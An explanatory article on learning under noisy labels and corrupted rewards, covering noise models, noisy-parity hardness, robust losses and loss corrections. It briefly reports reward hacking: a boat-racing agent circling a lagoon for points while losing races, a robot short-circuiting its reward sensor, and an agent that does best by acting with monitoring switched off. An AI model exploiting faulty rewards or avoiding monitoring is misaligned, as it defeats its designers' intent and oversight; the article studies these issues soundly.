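# Learning from noisy labels and corrupted rewards: what each kind of error lets a learner recover

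## How labels and rewards go wrong, and what it means to recover the truth

Machine learning programs learn from feedback, and some of the feedback is wrong. For example, a photograph of a dog may be labeled "cat", or a program that does not work may pass its tests. Researchers study noisy labels and corrupted rewards to find out what a learner can still learn when it isn't told which feedback is wrong.

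Errors in labels and rewards are common. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* that the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%. Automatic checking has not removed the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of programs that mark the output of language models, reports an audit of widely used mathematics checkers. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. More data overcomes some kinds of error but not others, and the error rate alone does not determine which.

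### Classifiers and agents

In classification, the learner receives examples, each labeled with its class, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". It uses them to produce a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any new email. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new email from the same source as the training examples.

Even with perfect labels, a classifier often cannot reach zero error. Suppose nine in ten emails with a certain wording are spam, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the tenth. The best rule labels them all spam and is wrong one time in ten. In general, let η(x) be the probability that an item with features x belongs to the positive class (here, spam). The best possible rule, the Bayes classifier, picks the more likely class for every x, so its error probability on items with features x is min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. Averaging this probability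 over all items gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach.

This uncertainty is part of the task. Label noise is the additional error introduced by whoever or whatever does the labelling, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses the word "noise" only for that. Task uncertainty and labelling error can look alike in the data. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The dataset's compilers found the images by searching for class names and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later version, about fifty people labelled each shrunken image. If we treat their disagreement as the task's uncertainty, the estimated lowest possible error is higher than the error an existing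 image classifier already achieves, which should be impossible. The extra disagreement arose because shrinking the images had made them harder to label.

Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a score. An agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) takes an action in some state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find out by trial which actions bring more reward. Its performance is usually measured by regret, which is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would have. For a language model, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and a verifier (a program or another model) marks the response 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

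### One picture: a truth and a faulty channel

Labels and rewards go wrong in the same way. Each starts as a true value, either the clean (correct) label or the true reward, which reflects what the designers want. This value passes through a faulty channel, and the learner receives only the output, called the noisy label or the observed reward. The noise rate is the probability that the output is wrong.

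| Setting | Truth | Channel | What the learner receives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Clean label | Annotator, labelling rule, web search | Noisy label | Few errors against clean labels |
| Reinforcement learning | True reward | Sensor, program, human supervisor | Observed reward | High true reward |
| Language model with a verifier | Whether the response is correct | Answer checker, software tests, judge model | 1 or 0 | Correct responses |

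van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, write the channel as a Markov kernel: a table that gives, for every possible truth, the probability of each thing the learner might see. Take an annotator who lets through three spam messages in ten and never condemns a good one. Her table has 0.7 and 0.3 in the row for spam, and 0 and 1 in the row for legitimate mail. If 40% of incoming mail is spam, she marks 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of it as spam, and the learner sees the 28%.

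*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applies the same kind of table to rewards, with one probability that a high reward is observed as a low one and another for the reverse. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) lets the corruption depend on the state, using a function that takes a state and a true reward and returns an observed reward. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The function returns the maximum reward in that state, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged in a state with no fault.

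A learner can measure only how well it matches the channel's output. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, therefore distinguishes a classifier's risk, which is its error against correct labels, from its disagreement rate, which is its mismatch with the labels the learner receives. The two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a hand-written rule marks every message containing the word "invoice" as spam, and its only errors are on legitimate invoices, which make up 5% of the mail. A perfect classifier disagrees with these labels 5% of the time, while a classifier that copies the rule never disagrees with them but is wrong about every legitimate invoice.

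Unlike an email classifier, which has no effect on which emails arrive, a reinforcement learning agent determines which states it visits through its policy, so it may encounter faulty rewards more often as it learns. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The trained agent spent its races in the one corner of the course where the reward was faulty.

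### Four questions about the errors

Suppose a company's staff label 10,000 emails to train a spam filter. One employee knows spam perfectly well but hits the wrong key once in fifty messages. A second is the lenient annotator, who passes three spam messages in ten. The remaining mail goes through the invoice rule. All of them produce wrong labels, and four questions bring out how different those labels are:

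- What does the chance of an error depend on?
- If someone labels the same item again, can the error go away?
- Are errors on different items independent?
- What does the learner know about the errors?

A slip of the hand is random classification noise because it depends on nothing about the message. The lenient annotator's errors are class-conditional because they depend only on the clean label, and occur only when that label is spam. The invoice rule's errors are instance-dependent because they depend on the message itself. These categories are less distinct in practice. A real lenient annotator probably passes borderline spam more often than obvious spam, so her errors also depend on the message. For this reason, *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) separates random human slips from items that people find hard to classify, and predicts that the slips will be easier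 to fix. Corruption is adversarial when the errors depend on somebody's intentions, as when a spammer with access to the training set reverses the labels that will do the most damage.

Many papers sort the same cases into "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", by analogy with the statistics of missing data, but they do not always define these names the same way. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), "not at random" covers any error that depends on an item's features, whereas Diochnos calls those errors "at random" and reserves "not at random" for adversarial errors.

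Errors also differ in whether they change on repetition. The careless employee will probably get a mislabeled message right if she sees it again next week, but the invoice rule will give the same message the same wrong label every time. An error is transient if it is drawn at random at each repetition, and persistent if it stays fixed for each item. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2018), in *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem*, study persistent error in a sorting task where the algorithm can query whether two items belong together. Each answer is wrong with some probability, and repeating the query returns the same answer. Storing a careless mistake in a database also makes it persistent, because every training run then reads the same wrong label.

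A stored slip doesn't help predict errors on other messages, though. The invoice rule gets every legitimate invoice wrong, and a learner can pick up that pattern. Persistent error that similar items share is called systematic error. Correlated errors also occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among verifier failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. They also cite a study in which nine leading judge models together were worth about two independent votes.

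How much the learner knows about the errors varies. The company might know the rate of slips, because two people labelled a sample of the mail, or it might know only an upper bound. If a saboteur is altering labels, it might know the saboteur's budget, such as no more than 100 altered labels in 10,000. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which items are open to tampering, from poisoning, where the attacker chooses the targets within a fixed budget. Sometimes the learner knows that certain items are sound. The robot in Everitt and colleagues, for example, can trust its reward when it is back in the laboratory. Sometimes the learner can request an audit, which is a trusted check of one particular label or output, but often it knows nothing beyond the data.

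### Grades of recovery

A learner can recover the truth without finding out which labels are wrong. Van Rooyen and Williamson call a channel reconstructible when some linear transformation undoes its effect on the distribution of the data. The lenient annotator's channel is reconstructible because anyone who knows that she catches seven spam messages in ten can divide the observed 28% by 0.7 to recover the true 40%, without learning which of the messages she passed are spam. A learner needs only the proportions, since the Bayes classifier depends only on how likely each class is for each kind of item.

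Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the observed data determines it, so a learner with enough data can recover it. In the best case, the target itself is identifiable, and the learner can eventually get the same classifier or policy from noisy data as from clean data, though it needs more examples.

In a worse case, some error remains however much data the learner gets. Suppose a saboteur can reverse 1% of the labels, and uses them all on one kind of message that makes up 1% of the mail. The labels for that kind are then consistently wrong, so the learner gets those messages wrong and the rest right. A larger training set doesn't help, because the number of labels the saboteur can reverse grows with it. The small amount of error that no quantity of such data removes is called an error floor.

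It is worse still when the candidate truths differ widely and the data cannot narrow them down. Suppose an annotator has marked as spam all mail from ten firms that send newsletters, and nobody knows which firms she was right about. If each firm sends either only spam or only legitimate mail, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate truths, all of which would have produced the same labels. A million more messages labeled by the same annotator would not rule out any of them, but auditing a single newsletter would cut them to 512. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines such a set for language models. It assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and it calls the possible ways of dividing the accepted responses into right and wrong the compatible correctness assignments.

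In the worst case, an annotator labels each message by tossing a coin. Her labels have the same distribution whatever the truth is, so they don't rule out any possibility and the learner recovers nothing.

When several candidate truths would produce identical data, how much the ambiguity matters depends on the decision the learner has to make. Van Rooyen and Williamson measure this by the separation of two truths, which is the smallest combined regret that any single action incurs under both. If the separation is zero, one action is best under both truths, so the learner doesn't need to know which holds. Otherwise, every action incurs some regret under at least one of them.

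### What the data contain and what a computer can extract

Learning theory considers both whether the data determine the answer and whether a computer can find it in reasonable time. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner must with high probability find a rule with small error, using a number of examples that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Diochnos calls an algorithm efficient only if its running time also grows at most polynomially.

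A learner can have enough data to identify the right answer but no known practical way to find it. Suppose each item is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its label records whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, but some labels are flipped at random. A learner that tested every possible set of positions against a large enough sample could pick out the right one, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, about 10³⁰, and no computer can try them all. Diochnos lists finding an efficient method for this problem as a central open question, and notes that several cryptographic constructions rely on its presumed difficulty. *More Supervision, Less Computation* (2016) studies another classification problem with corrupted labels and sets separate limits on what can be learned from the data and what can be computed efficiently. A better algorithm might help when computation is the obstacle,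 but not when the data do not contain the answer.

### Missing rewards and false ones

A reward can also fail to arrive. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) places a monitor between the agent and its rewards, which shows the agent either the true reward or a blank. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is still to maximize the rewards she would have given. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Its best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off and collect the reward without seeing it.

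Missing rewards also leave a set of candidates for the truth. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go up to find gold bars, right to find a snake, or left to find either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe what lies to the left. Their standard for such cases is the minimax-optimal policy, which does best in the worst case among the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, and here it goes up for the gold.

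An agent can tell when a reward is missing, so it can keep track of the outcomes it has never observed and plan to observe or avoid them. But a false reward looks like any other number, and the boat in the lagoon received no information that distinguished its bad points from good ones.

Missing labels can become false ones when they are recorded as negatives. Suppose users report 30% of the spam they receive, and the company records every unreported message as legitimate. The other 70% of the spam is then mislabeled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* describes this as one-sided label noise, in which only positive examples, here spam, are mislabeled. The company could avoid these errors by recording the messages as "unreported" instead.

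## Random classification noise: every label equally likely to be flipped

The careless employee, who knows spam when she sees it but sometimes hits the wrong key, makes the easiest errors for a learner to overcome. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published the standard model of such errors in 1988. In their model, each label is flipped independently with the same probability η (the noise rate), which is below one half. The learner receives each example with its resulting label but isn't told whether the label was flipped.

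### The best classifier does not change

Suppose that messages with a certain wording are spam with probability p. The employee marks such a message as spam if it is spam and she doesn't slip, which has probability (1 − η)p, or if it is legitimate and she does slip, which has probability η(1 − p). The probability q of a spam label is therefore

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

If an input's true label is positive with probability p, and each label is flipped with probability η, then its noisy label is positive with probability q = (1 − 2η)p + η. Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½). When η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so q lies on the same side of one half as p. The Bayes classifier picks the more likely class, so it makes the same choice from noisy labels as from clean ones. The noise does shrink the margin over one half. With p = 0.8 and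 η = 0.2, q is 0.68, so the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.18. At η = ½, q is one half whatever p is, and the noisy labels carry no information about the true ones.

A learner that doesn't know η cannot work out p. A noisy probability of 0.68 could come from p = 0.8 with η = 0.2, from p = 0.95 with η = 0.3, or from p = 0.68 with no noise at all. But p is above one half in every case, so the learner can still identify the best classifier.

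The same algebra applies to whole classifiers. Diochnos shows that a classifier's disagreement with the noisy labels equals η + (1 − 2η) times its true error. At η = 0.2, spam filters with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels. The better filter still disagrees less, whereas the invoice rule's labels could reverse the ranking. The equation holds even when none of the available filters is perfect.

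### What the noise costs in data

Noise makes the two filters harder to tell apart. The gap between them is 5 percentage points on clean labels, 3 points at η = 0.2, and 1 point at η = 0.4. The error in an average over m examples is typically proportional to 1/√m, so detecting a gap one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many examples. In general, the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, a learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples at η = 0.2, 25 times as many at η = 0.4, and 2,500 times as many at η = 0.49.

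Angluin and Laird turned this into a guarantee. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of |H| rules, one of which is perfect, and knows an upper bound η_b < ½ on the noise rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels has true error below ε, provided the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

A rule with true error ε or more disagrees with the labels at least ε(1 − 2η) more often than the perfect rule does. The learner therefore needs to estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within half that gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average falls from its expected value, limits the chance that any one estimate is off by more than this, and adding up these chances over all the rules gives the formula. With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 5,900 examples suffice at η_b = 0.2 and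 about 53,000 at η_b = 0.4. Laird later improved the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The learner can find η_b, an upper bound on the noise rate η, from the noisy data. A perfect rule disagrees with a label only when noise has flipped it, so the smallest disagreement rate among the rules approaches η as the data grow. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each on a fresh sample, and stops at the first guess that exceeds the smallest observed disagreement rate by a safe margin.

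### Learning from averages

The guarantee covers the amount of data but not how to find the rule with the least disagreement. Conjunctions, for example, are rules that mark a message as spam only if it meets every condition on a list. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts 3ⁿ of them over n yes-or-no features, since a rule can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it. For 100 features that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ rules, too many to check one by one. With clean labels, a learner can avoid this search by starting with every possible condition and removing any that some spam message violates. With noisy labels this fails, because one legitimate message marked as spam can remove a condition that belongs in the rule.

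In 1993 Michael Kearns proposed a general remedy, the statistical query model, in which the learner sees only averages over examples, never the individual examples. The learner decides whether "contains a link" belongs in the rule as follows.

1. It asks what share of all mail is spam without a link, and states how accurate the answer must be.
2. With clean labels, it would estimate this share directly from a sample.
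3. With noisy labels, the share it observes is (1 − 2η) times the true share, plus η times the share of all mail without a link. It can measure the last quantity exactly as before, because no labels enter into it.
4. It subtracts the second term and divides by 1 − 2η.

Suppose half of all mail has no link, η is 0.2, and 13.6% of the sampled mail has a spam label and no link. The corrected share is (0.136 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.06. Some spam has no link, so the learner drops the link condition. If the sample figure were 10%, the corrected share would be zero and the learner would keep the condition.

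The same correction works for any average that involves the labels. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies the sampling error, so the learner again needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data. If η is unknown, the learner can run the procedure with several guesses for η and keep the rule that disagrees least with a fresh noisy sample. Most known efficient learning algorithms have a version that uses only averages, and every such version tolerates random classification noise.

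### Parity with noise

The main exception is the secret-positions problem from the previous section, where the label records whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd. With clean labels, each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For strings of length 100, a little over 100 examples usually determine the secret, and Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, finds it quickly.

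Averages are almost useless for learning parity rules. On random strings, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time, so a single query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² rules. If the learner measures a query's correlation to within 0.001 and finds none, it rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ candidates. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, also works from averages. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, gives a short proof that gradient-based learners cannot solve the problem in polynomial time.

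Gaussian elimination doesn't use averages, but it fails under noise because it adds equations together. The sum of t noisy equations is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ. At η = 0.2 this is 0.68 for two equations and 0.503 for ten. For fifty, a typical number when there are 100 unknowns, it exceeds one half by about four parts in a trillion.

The data contain enough information to identify the secret. A wrong parity rule errs on half of all random strings, so the learner can set ε = ½ in the bound above. For 100 positions and η = 0.2, about 1,600 examples then suffice to do this with 95% probability.

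The best known way to find the secret is to look for sums of only a few equations. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) explains the algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It divides the n positions into blocks and sorts the strings into buckets according to their digits in the last block. Adding two strings from the same bucket cancels that block. Repeating this block by block eventually leaves strings with a single 1, and the label of such a string indicates, though not reliably, whether that position belongs to the secret. Each of these labels combines at most about √n examples, or ten for n = 100, so a majority vote over tens of thousands of them can overcome the noise. But finding enough matches takes 2^O(n/log n) examples and a similar amount of time. In 2005 Lyubashevsky cut the number of examples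 to slightly more than n by adding random groups of them together to make artificial ones, but this raised the running time to 2^O(n/log log n).

Much lower noise makes the problem easy. At a noise rate of (log n)/n, a batch of n equations is free of errors with probability about 1/n, so a learner can draw batches until elimination succeeds. At (log n)²/n, that probability is below one in 10²⁰ for n = 1,000. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm is known at this higher rate.

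When strings have few ones, there is also a gap between what is possible with unlimited computing power and what efficient methods are known to achieve. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) considers strings of length n with exactly k ones and a noise rate that falls as n grows. With unlimited computing power, 2n examples are enough to distinguish the labels from coin tosses. One simple efficient method looks for two identical strings and compares their labels, which takes about n^(k/2) examples. For n = 1,000 and k = 4, that is a million examples rather than 2,000. The paper improves the best known trade-off between noise and data, but it is still an open question where the problem becomes easy.

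### Whether the assumption survived 2026

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call its hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography. They show that, for noise rates that shrink as a power of n, noisy parity is hard if certain decoding problems are hard in the worst case. It is still unknown whether more standard worst-case assumptions imply that noisy parity is hard. Such assumptions already support the hardness of a close relative, learning with errors (LWE), which replaces the odd-or-even sum with a sum modulo a larger number, and the flips with small random errors.

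An internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that undermined part of the LWE family in November 2026. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), two structured versions, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but ordinary LWE apparently still does. Anthropic released four papers, and according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, the kind built on LWE. The weakened versions have extra algebraic structure, which the standard noisy parity problem lacks.

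Kothari and colleagues wrote on September 25, 2026 that the algorithms of 2003 and 2005 were still the best known for noisy parity. Later papers kept assuming that noisy parity and LWE are hard. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) uses LWE to derive new limits on learning decision trees. It also cites a result that bases the hardness of learning another class of logical rules on the hardness of sparse noisy parity. Nobody appears to have refuted the noisy parity assumption by November, but its main support is still that nobody has found a fast algorithm.

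### A popular method that harmless noise defeats

A standard training method can miss the best classifier even when that classifier is easy to compute. The number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly, so most methods minimize a smoother loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Boosting methods such as AdaBoost combine weak rules into a weighted vote, and many, called convex potential boosters, choose the weights by minimizing a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. In 2008 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that for any convex potential booster and any noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that a simple rule classifies perfectly, but on which the booster does no better than guessing once labels are flipped at that rate.

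In their construction, each item has two scores, and the correct label is positive exactly when the first score is positive. A quarter of the positive items have scores (1, 0), a quarter have (0.05, 0.25), and half have (0.05, −0.05). The negative items have the same scores with both signs reversed. The learner gives each score a weight and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. AdaBoost's loss on an item is e^(−s), where s is the weighted sum, with its sign reversed if the label is negative.

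With clean labels, increasing the weight on the first score drives the loss toward zero and gets every item right. With η = 0.2, however, a large first weight produces a huge loss on every mislabeled (1, 0) item, so the loss is lowest with weights of about 0.79 and 1.38. The (0.05, −0.05) items then get a weighted sum of 0.05 × 0.79 − 0.05 × 1.38 ≈ −0.03, so the classifier gets them and their mirror images wrong, which together make up half of all items. These weights minimize the average loss over the whole distribution, so a larger sample would only bring the learner closer to them.

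Despite this result, AdaBoost reaches the best classifier if its weak rules are rich enough and training stops at a suitable time, as Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. In the example, a richer learner could treat each kind of item separately and would find that 80% of each kind's labels are correct.

### Losses that preserve the ranking

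Changing the loss also solves the problem. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, the losses against all possible labels add up to the same constant C. With two classes, a prediction with loss L against the clean label then has loss C − L against the flipped one. Its average loss under noise is

(1 − η)L + η(C − L) = (1 − 2η)L + ηC.

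This is the same equation as the one for disagreement rates, so the model with the lowest average loss on clean labels also has the lowest average loss on noisy labels, even when the set of models is limited. The loss that counts mistakes is symmetric because each prediction is wrong for every label but one.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is not symmetric. It equals −ln u, where u is the model's probability for the observed label. When the model predicts 90% and 10%, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 2.4, and when it predicts 99% and 1%, they add up to 4.6. Noise therefore penalizes confidence, as in the boosting example. Mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − u), is symmetric because its losses over the K possible labels always add up to 2(K − 1).

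Hu and Ma note that mean absolute error is hard to train with. Its slope helps explain why. When a network gives the observed label probability u, cross-entropy pushes that label's score up with strength 1 − u, and mean absolute error with strength 2u(1 − u). An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so the two strengths are about 0.99 and 0.02. Under mean absolute error, labels to which the network gives a low probability therefore have little effect on training. This protects the network from wrong labels but also slows its learning from correct ones.

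Researchers have tried several compromises. Generalized cross-entropy combines the two losses, and active passive loss pairs a term that resists noise with one that speeds up fitting. Asymmetric losses relax the constant-sum condition, requiring only that when the possible labels have unequal weights, the prediction with the lowest weighted loss fits the label with the most weight. In Hu and Ma's plots, networks trained with two such losses improve quickly and then, under several kinds of noise, stall or get worse as they begin to memorize wrong labels.

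### More than two classes

With more classes, learners can tolerate much more noise. Suppose there are K classes, and each label is wrong with probability α, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. If an item belongs to class k with probability p_k, its label is k with probability

q_k = (1 − α)p_k + (α/(K − 1))(1 − p_k) = (1 − αK/(K − 1))p_k + α/(K − 1).

The factor in front of p_k is positive whenever α < (K − 1)/K, so the most likely class remains the most likely label. The threshold is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. If 80% of labels are wrong in a ten-class task where the input determines the class, the correct class still gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class gets 8.9%.

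Priebe and colleagues extend this to neural networks. They assume that the network is consistent, meaning that its estimates of the label probabilities converge on the true ones as the data grow. When the network is trained on noisy labels, its estimates converge on the q_k. Below the threshold, the largest q_k belongs to the same class as the largest p_k, so the network's error converges on the Bayes error without any correction for noise. Earlier work proved that several kinds of network are consistent when suitably trained, including some with more parameters than training examples. An earlier guarantee for networks whose training is stopped early held only for noise rates up to 1/(4(K − 1)), or 2.8% for ten classes.

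In experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%. When every wrong label was instead the next class in a fixed order, so that a mislabeled 3 always became a 4, each class had only one competitor, and the noise rate that a learner could tolerate dropped to one half. A learner can therefore do well with labels that are wrong 60% of the time if the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, but not if each class's errors all go to the same wrong class.

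## Class-conditional noise: error rates that differ by class and are unknown

Real labelling errors usually affect some classes more than others. Annotators confuse dogs with cats more often than with airplanes, for example. When errors depend only on the clean label (class-conditional noise), a transition matrix lists the probability of each outcome, with one row for each clean class and one column for each noisy label. Suppose an annotator marks 40% of spam as legitimate and 10% of legitimate mail as spam. Her matrix is:

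| Clean label | Marked as spam | Marked as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Legitimate | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1, so a matrix for K classes has K(K − 1) independent entries. That is two for a spam filter and 90 for a task with ten classes.

### Why an uncorrected classifier cuts in the wrong place

Suppose messages with a certain wording are spam with probability p. The annotator marks a share q of them as spam, where

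q = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5p + 0.1.

A classifier that fits her labels without correcting for their errors marks these messages as spam only when q is above one half, which means p is above 0.8. If p is 0.7, only 45% of the labels are "spam", so the classifier lets the messages through and is wrong about 70% of them. The best rule would mark them as spam and be wrong about 30%.

The decision threshold moves because the noisy labels penalize one kind of mistake more than the other. A classifier that passes a spam message disagrees with the noisy label 60% of the time, while one that flags it disagrees 40% of the time, a difference of 20 percentage points. Flagging a legitimate message instead of passing it raises the disagreement rate from 10% to 90%, a difference of 80 points. A classifier that minimizes disagreement therefore flags a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed four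 to one.

With enough cleanly labeled data, the nearest-neighbor method, which classifies an item by a vote among the most similar training examples, finds the best rule. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* gives examples in which the method converges on the wrong rule under class-conditional noise, so more data does not help. The paper also shows that the same happens to any method that would learn to predict the noisy labels as well as possible.

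This annotator's errors change the classifier's decision only for messages with p between 0.5 and 0.8. If the text always determined the class, there would be no such messages, and the errors would do no lasting harm. Even then, higher error rates can make the classifier fail. For the company whose users report only 30% of their spam, q is 0.3p, which never reaches one half, so the classifier never marks anything as spam.

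### Corrections for a known matrix

The simplest repair is to move the cut. A message with p = 0.5 gets a spam label 35% of the time, so the learner should condemn messages when q exceeds 0.35. In general, let ρ₊ be the share of positive items that the annotator marks as negative, and ρ₋ the share of negative items that she marks as positive. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that the right cut is

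(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2,

provided that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1. For the unreported spam, the cut is 0.15. If the two rates add up to exactly 1, q is the same for every message and the labels carry no information. Only the difference between the rates affects the cut. Equal rates leave it at one half, as with random classification noise.

Moving the cut requires good estimates of q. A learner choosing among a limited set of filters can instead weight their disagreements with the labels. Natarajan and colleagues would count each disagreement with a spam label as 0.65 and each disagreement with a legitimate label as 0.35. Passing a spam message then adds 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 to a filter's score on average, while marking it as spam adds 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, a difference of 0.25. For a legitimate message, marking it as spam adds 0.315 and passing it adds 0.065, also a difference of 0.25. The two kinds of mistake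 count equally again, so the weighted score ranks filters by their true error.

**Backward correction** undoes the noise in the labels. The learner replaces each spam label with a number a and each legitimate label with a number b, chosen so that the average is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail:

0.6a + 0.4b = 1 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.

The solution is a = 1.8 and b = −0.2. For spam, the average is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1, and for legitimate mail it is 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0. For the messages with 45% spam labels, it is 0.45 × 1.8 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.7, which is the true p.

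*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) applies this to any loss and any number of classes. Its method, backward correction, lists a prediction's loss against each possible label and multiplies that list by the inverse of the transition matrix. Averaging over the noisy labels multiplies the list by the transition matrix, which cancels the inverse and leaves the clean loss. In the example, a message marked as spam counts as 1.8 times the loss against "spam" minus 0.8 times the loss against "legitimate". The corrected loss has the right average for every model, so backward correction works even when the set of models is limited. The same inverse can correct rewards.

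In the bounds of Natarajan and colleagues, correcting the labels multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). This factor is 2 here, so the learner needs about four times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. With error rates of 50% and 48%, the corrected labels would be 26 and −24, and a few unlucky labels could dominate the average.

The negative weights cause a further problem for neural networks. The corrected loss for a message marked as legitimate is 1.2 times the loss against "legitimate" minus 0.2 times the loss against "spam". With cross-entropy, the second loss grows without limit as the network becomes certain that the message is legitimate, so the corrected loss falls toward minus infinity. A network that can fit each message separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of the noisy labels. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*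 (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis because of this instability.

**Forward correction** leaves the labels unchanged and applies the error rates to the prediction. If the network gives a message probability u of being spam, the learner computes 0.5u + 0.1, the probability that the annotator would mark it as spam, and compares that with the annotator's label. Cross-entropy is lowest when this probability equals the actual share of spam labels, 0.5p + 0.1, where p is the true probability of spam, so the best u is p. The loss is never negative, and the method requires no matrix inversion. But the guarantee applies only to the best possible prediction, so it assumes the network is flexible enough to represent p.

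In experiments on images and text, Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction generally did better than backward correction, and that errors in the estimated matrix were the main thing preventing near-perfect robustness. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares exact and estimated matrices on CIFAR-10. With 80% of labels wrong and the errors evenly spread, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the exact matrix and 66.7% with an estimated one. With 40% asymmetric noise, the figures were 87.5% and 85.5%. Feng and colleagues found that even with the exact matrix, accuracy peaked and then fell back to the uncorrected level during long training.

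### Two measures that keep their ranking

A learner that doesn't know the matrix can still find the best classifier by some measures, such as balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes. Suppose 40% of the mail is spam and the annotator marks 30% of all mail as spam. If a fifth of the mail she marks as spam is legitimate, then about 23% of the mail she marks as legitimate is spam.

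Let m be the share of real spam that a filter misses, and f the share of legitimate mail that it marks as spam. Measured against the annotator's labels, its two error rates are 0.8m + 0.2(1 − f) and 0.77f + 0.23(1 − m). Their sum is 0.57(m + f) + 0.43, so the measured balanced error, which is the average of the two rates, is 0.57 times the true one plus 0.215 for any filter. Filters with true balanced errors of 10% and 20% have measured errors of about 27% and 33%, so the better filter still has the lower measured error.

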